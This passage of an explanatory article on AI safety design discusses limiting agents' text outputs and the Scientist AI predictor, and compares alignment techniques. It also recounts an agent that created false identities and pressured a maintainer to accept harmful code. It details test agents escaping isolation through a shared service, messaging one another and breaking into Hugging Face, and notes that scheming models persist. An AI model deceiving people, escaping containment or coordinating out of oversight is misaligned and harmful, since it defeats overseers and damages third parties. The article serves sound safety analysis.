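| A misleading note causes a worker to do something harmful | Remains | Remains | Remains |

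The company can combine the three designs, for instance by having the clerk approve payments the agent chooses through the form, but none of the designs removes the last hazard.

### Why text is harder to limit

The harm a piece of text does depends on who reads it and what they do next. Suppose an agent that isn't permitted to change the company's supplier list writes to a clerk who is, "This supplier has a new bank account, please update our records." The note is useful if the supplier really has a new account, but if the request came from a fraudster's fake invoice, the same note could cost the company thousands of pounds.

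The agent could affect the warehouse vehicle in the same way without any connection to it. Suppose it also drafts work orders, and one of them tells a technician to make the laser scanner stop the vehicle for objects within 1.2 metres, when the correct distance is 2 metres. At 2 m/s, the vehicle covers 1 metre before its brakes act, which leaves 0.2 metres for braking:

speed on reaching the person = √(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.2) ≈ 1.8 m/s

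A technician who checked the order against the manual would reject it, but one in a hurry might not.

Designers cannot check every possible note. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁶, possible 200-character notes. A shorter maximum length would not help much, since "ignore the scanner alarm" is only 24 characters long.

Lu and Bengio describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent with internet access tried to get harmful code into a real public software project. The agent could not accept the change itself, so it created false identities to make the change look independently supported and sent misleading messages pressing the project's human maintainer to accept it. It continued even after someone had identified the code as harmful.

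The invoice company could replace free text with a menu of fixed messages, such as "amount differs from order" and "no delivery recorded". If there are only ten messages, somebody can check each one against everyone who might read it. However, the agent could then no longer explain an unusual case, which may be when the clerk most needs an explanation. Alternatively, the company could limit what a reader can do based on a note. For example, it could change a supplier's bank details only after phoning a number it already has on file.

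### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

OpenAI's technical report describes the isolation the company had relied on. Each test ran in its own closed environment without direct internet access. The agents could install software through a shared internal service, which was meant to remove the need to contact outside sites. Agents on separate tests were supposed to work independently.

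The isolation failed because removing the agents' direct internet connection left an indirect one, through a shared service they had permission to use. Agents exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet, and also used it to leave messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI also let outside researchers working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

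The two accounts differ on the agents' aim. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the test online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Both connect the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Stopping and reporting failure would have been a safe state, but the agents rarely gave up.

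The number of agents mattered too. Suppose each one had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in the isolation:

chance that at least one of 1,200 finds a gap = 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

Once one agent found a gap, it could tell the others, so a single weakness could defeat many separate test environments. The agents also used other people's credentials they found exposed on the internet. Not giving the invoice agent a bank credential would likewise be a weak limit if somebody had left one in a file the agent could open.

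The three researchers in the METR investigation spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the records, and did not verify OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. The two reports agree on the main events, but both rely on OpenAI's records.

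OpenAI had received warnings. In May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. After a security alert on 27 June, the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the damaged service offline on 5 July but resumed security tests two days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence linking its own agents to it.

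OpenAI then stopped the tests and shut down the research models involved. It now assumes that any single part may fail, so it puts one set of network controls around each test and an independent set around the wider computer system. Monitors also read the models' written reasoning and alert staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it says this with hindsight. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

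Another agent escaped on 20 September, according to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the allegation that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until people stopped it. No court has tested the claim. If it is correct, the monitor worked but was not connected to an automatic stop.

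OpenAI suspended its most advanced training until 1 October. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports that the company later chose to train its leading models without internet access, using a large stored collection of web pages instead, which is a form of capability removal. Anthropic doubts that a stored collection can faithfully reproduce complex research on the web, and considers isolating the training computers difficult and expensive. The agents in July had no direct internet access either, so the benefit depends on closing the indirect routes as well.

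### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A language model that checks an agent's actions may have had much the same training as the agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a predictor for this job instead, as part of a design called Scientist AI. The predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given the evidence, and does not choose actions.

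In this design, software first converts the training data into statements that separate facts from claims. Given "The supplier wrote that the goods arrived", it records as fact that the supplier wrote this, and leaves open whether the goods arrived. Developers then train the predictor to give the probabilities that the evidence supports. Finally, a separate program proposes actions and uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to cause harm. If an action raises the risk too far above that of doing nothing, the program withholds it.

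The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. Suppose the predictor gives a 2 percent chance of serious loss if the company pays an invoice, and 0.1 percent if it waits:

increase in log-odds = ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) − ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 3.0

If the company has set the limit at 2, the payment does not go ahead.

The most distinctive requirement concerns training. Developers must never reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, because of what its answers caused after release. It can predict that a warning would make customers leave a supplier, but it gains nothing if they do. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. They argue that it takes away the reason for a model to learn to steer people, and prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

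chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply such a share. If R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in a million. The case that both are small rests on argument rather than measurements from a working system. R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, which a randomly chosen predictor is unlikely to give. C should be small because nothing in the training rewards those errors.

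The proof also assumes that nobody has chosen the training data or starting assumptions to produce harmful predictions. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, or interactions between predictors. The paper sets requirements for converting the training data but does not provide a finished method.

One objection is that a model trained to be accurate might learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would not reward such influence, because the effects of the model's answers never feed back into the same training run. Developers would have to resist a strong temptation to add that feedback by selecting between versions, since a company would normally keep whichever version its customers liked best.

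A second objection is that the predictor's answers may not reflect what its network has learned. The design requires explanations in ordinary language and includes a check that their probabilities are consistent, but according to the paper, some internal information may never appear in words. The wider system also depends on the predictor being right. The answer "This payment is unlikely to cause harm" resembles the camera system's report that the aisle is clear, because designers cannot forbid it and a wrong answer allows the action to proceed.

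Lu and Bengio therefore place the predictor among other safeguards, including conventional software controls, human approval and a separate monitor that the agent cannot influence. Bengio co-wrote both papers, so the second does not independently support the first.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Developers also use alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model behave as people intend. Combining several of them helps only if they fail under different conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail.

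The conditions include a sudden jump in ability, deception that appears early in training, and cooperation between models that are supposed to check each other. Another is a high "safety tax", meaning the technique is so expensive, or reduces performance so much, that developers may not use it.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
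| AI feedback | Another model rates them using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A predictor estimates what is true | 1, and 2 unclear |
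| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for a model, which then learns from the combined results | 2 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current models, but they all fail under the same five conditions. Adding AI feedback to human feedback may therefore give much less protection than the number of techniques suggests, just as a second camera network may miss the same people as the first. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the only condition under which both clearly fail is when a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations. Every technique in the table except Scientist AI fails under that condition.

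Scientist AI's clear weakness is the capability it gives up for safety. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong reason to use something else. They also doubt that a lack of goals would be enough to make a very capable system harmless, since a chatbot might persuade people to give it more access. They were assessing an earlier version of the proposal, published in 2025.

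Dung and Mai derived the counts by reasoning about each technique, not by testing, and they call the analysis exploratory. The counts also don't measure how likely each condition is. Still, the analysis is a good reason to include safeguards that do not depend on training, such as withholding the bank credential, which works the same way however the model behaves.

### Hazard elimination in frontier safety cases

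Developers of the most capable models have begun to write safety cases, the documented arguments that NASA asks for when a project proposes a safety-critical use of AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that many of these safety cases start too late. In those cases, developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests did not reveal dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but they argue mainly from the careful decisions they made throughout development.

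Feakins and colleagues recommend following the order of safety measures used in other industries, which starts with eliminating the hazard. They warn that elimination may not always be possible for frontier models. For example, a model may learn about chemical or biological weapons from its training data, and the data are too extensive for developers to remove all such material. Further training can make the model refuse dangerous requests, but some people will still find ways around the refusals.

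OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that extra training reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. This reduction is valuable, but it does not eliminate the hazard, since a developer who runs a million tasks could still see thousands of cases.

Whether a designer can eliminate a hazard also depends on how much of the system they control. A developer that sells a general-purpose model cannot know every tool customers will connect to it or every person who will read its answers. The warehouse company knows both and can eliminate unapproved payments by withholding one credential, without changing the model. It can then focus its safety case on the roughly ten wrong payments a year that the clerk is likely to miss.
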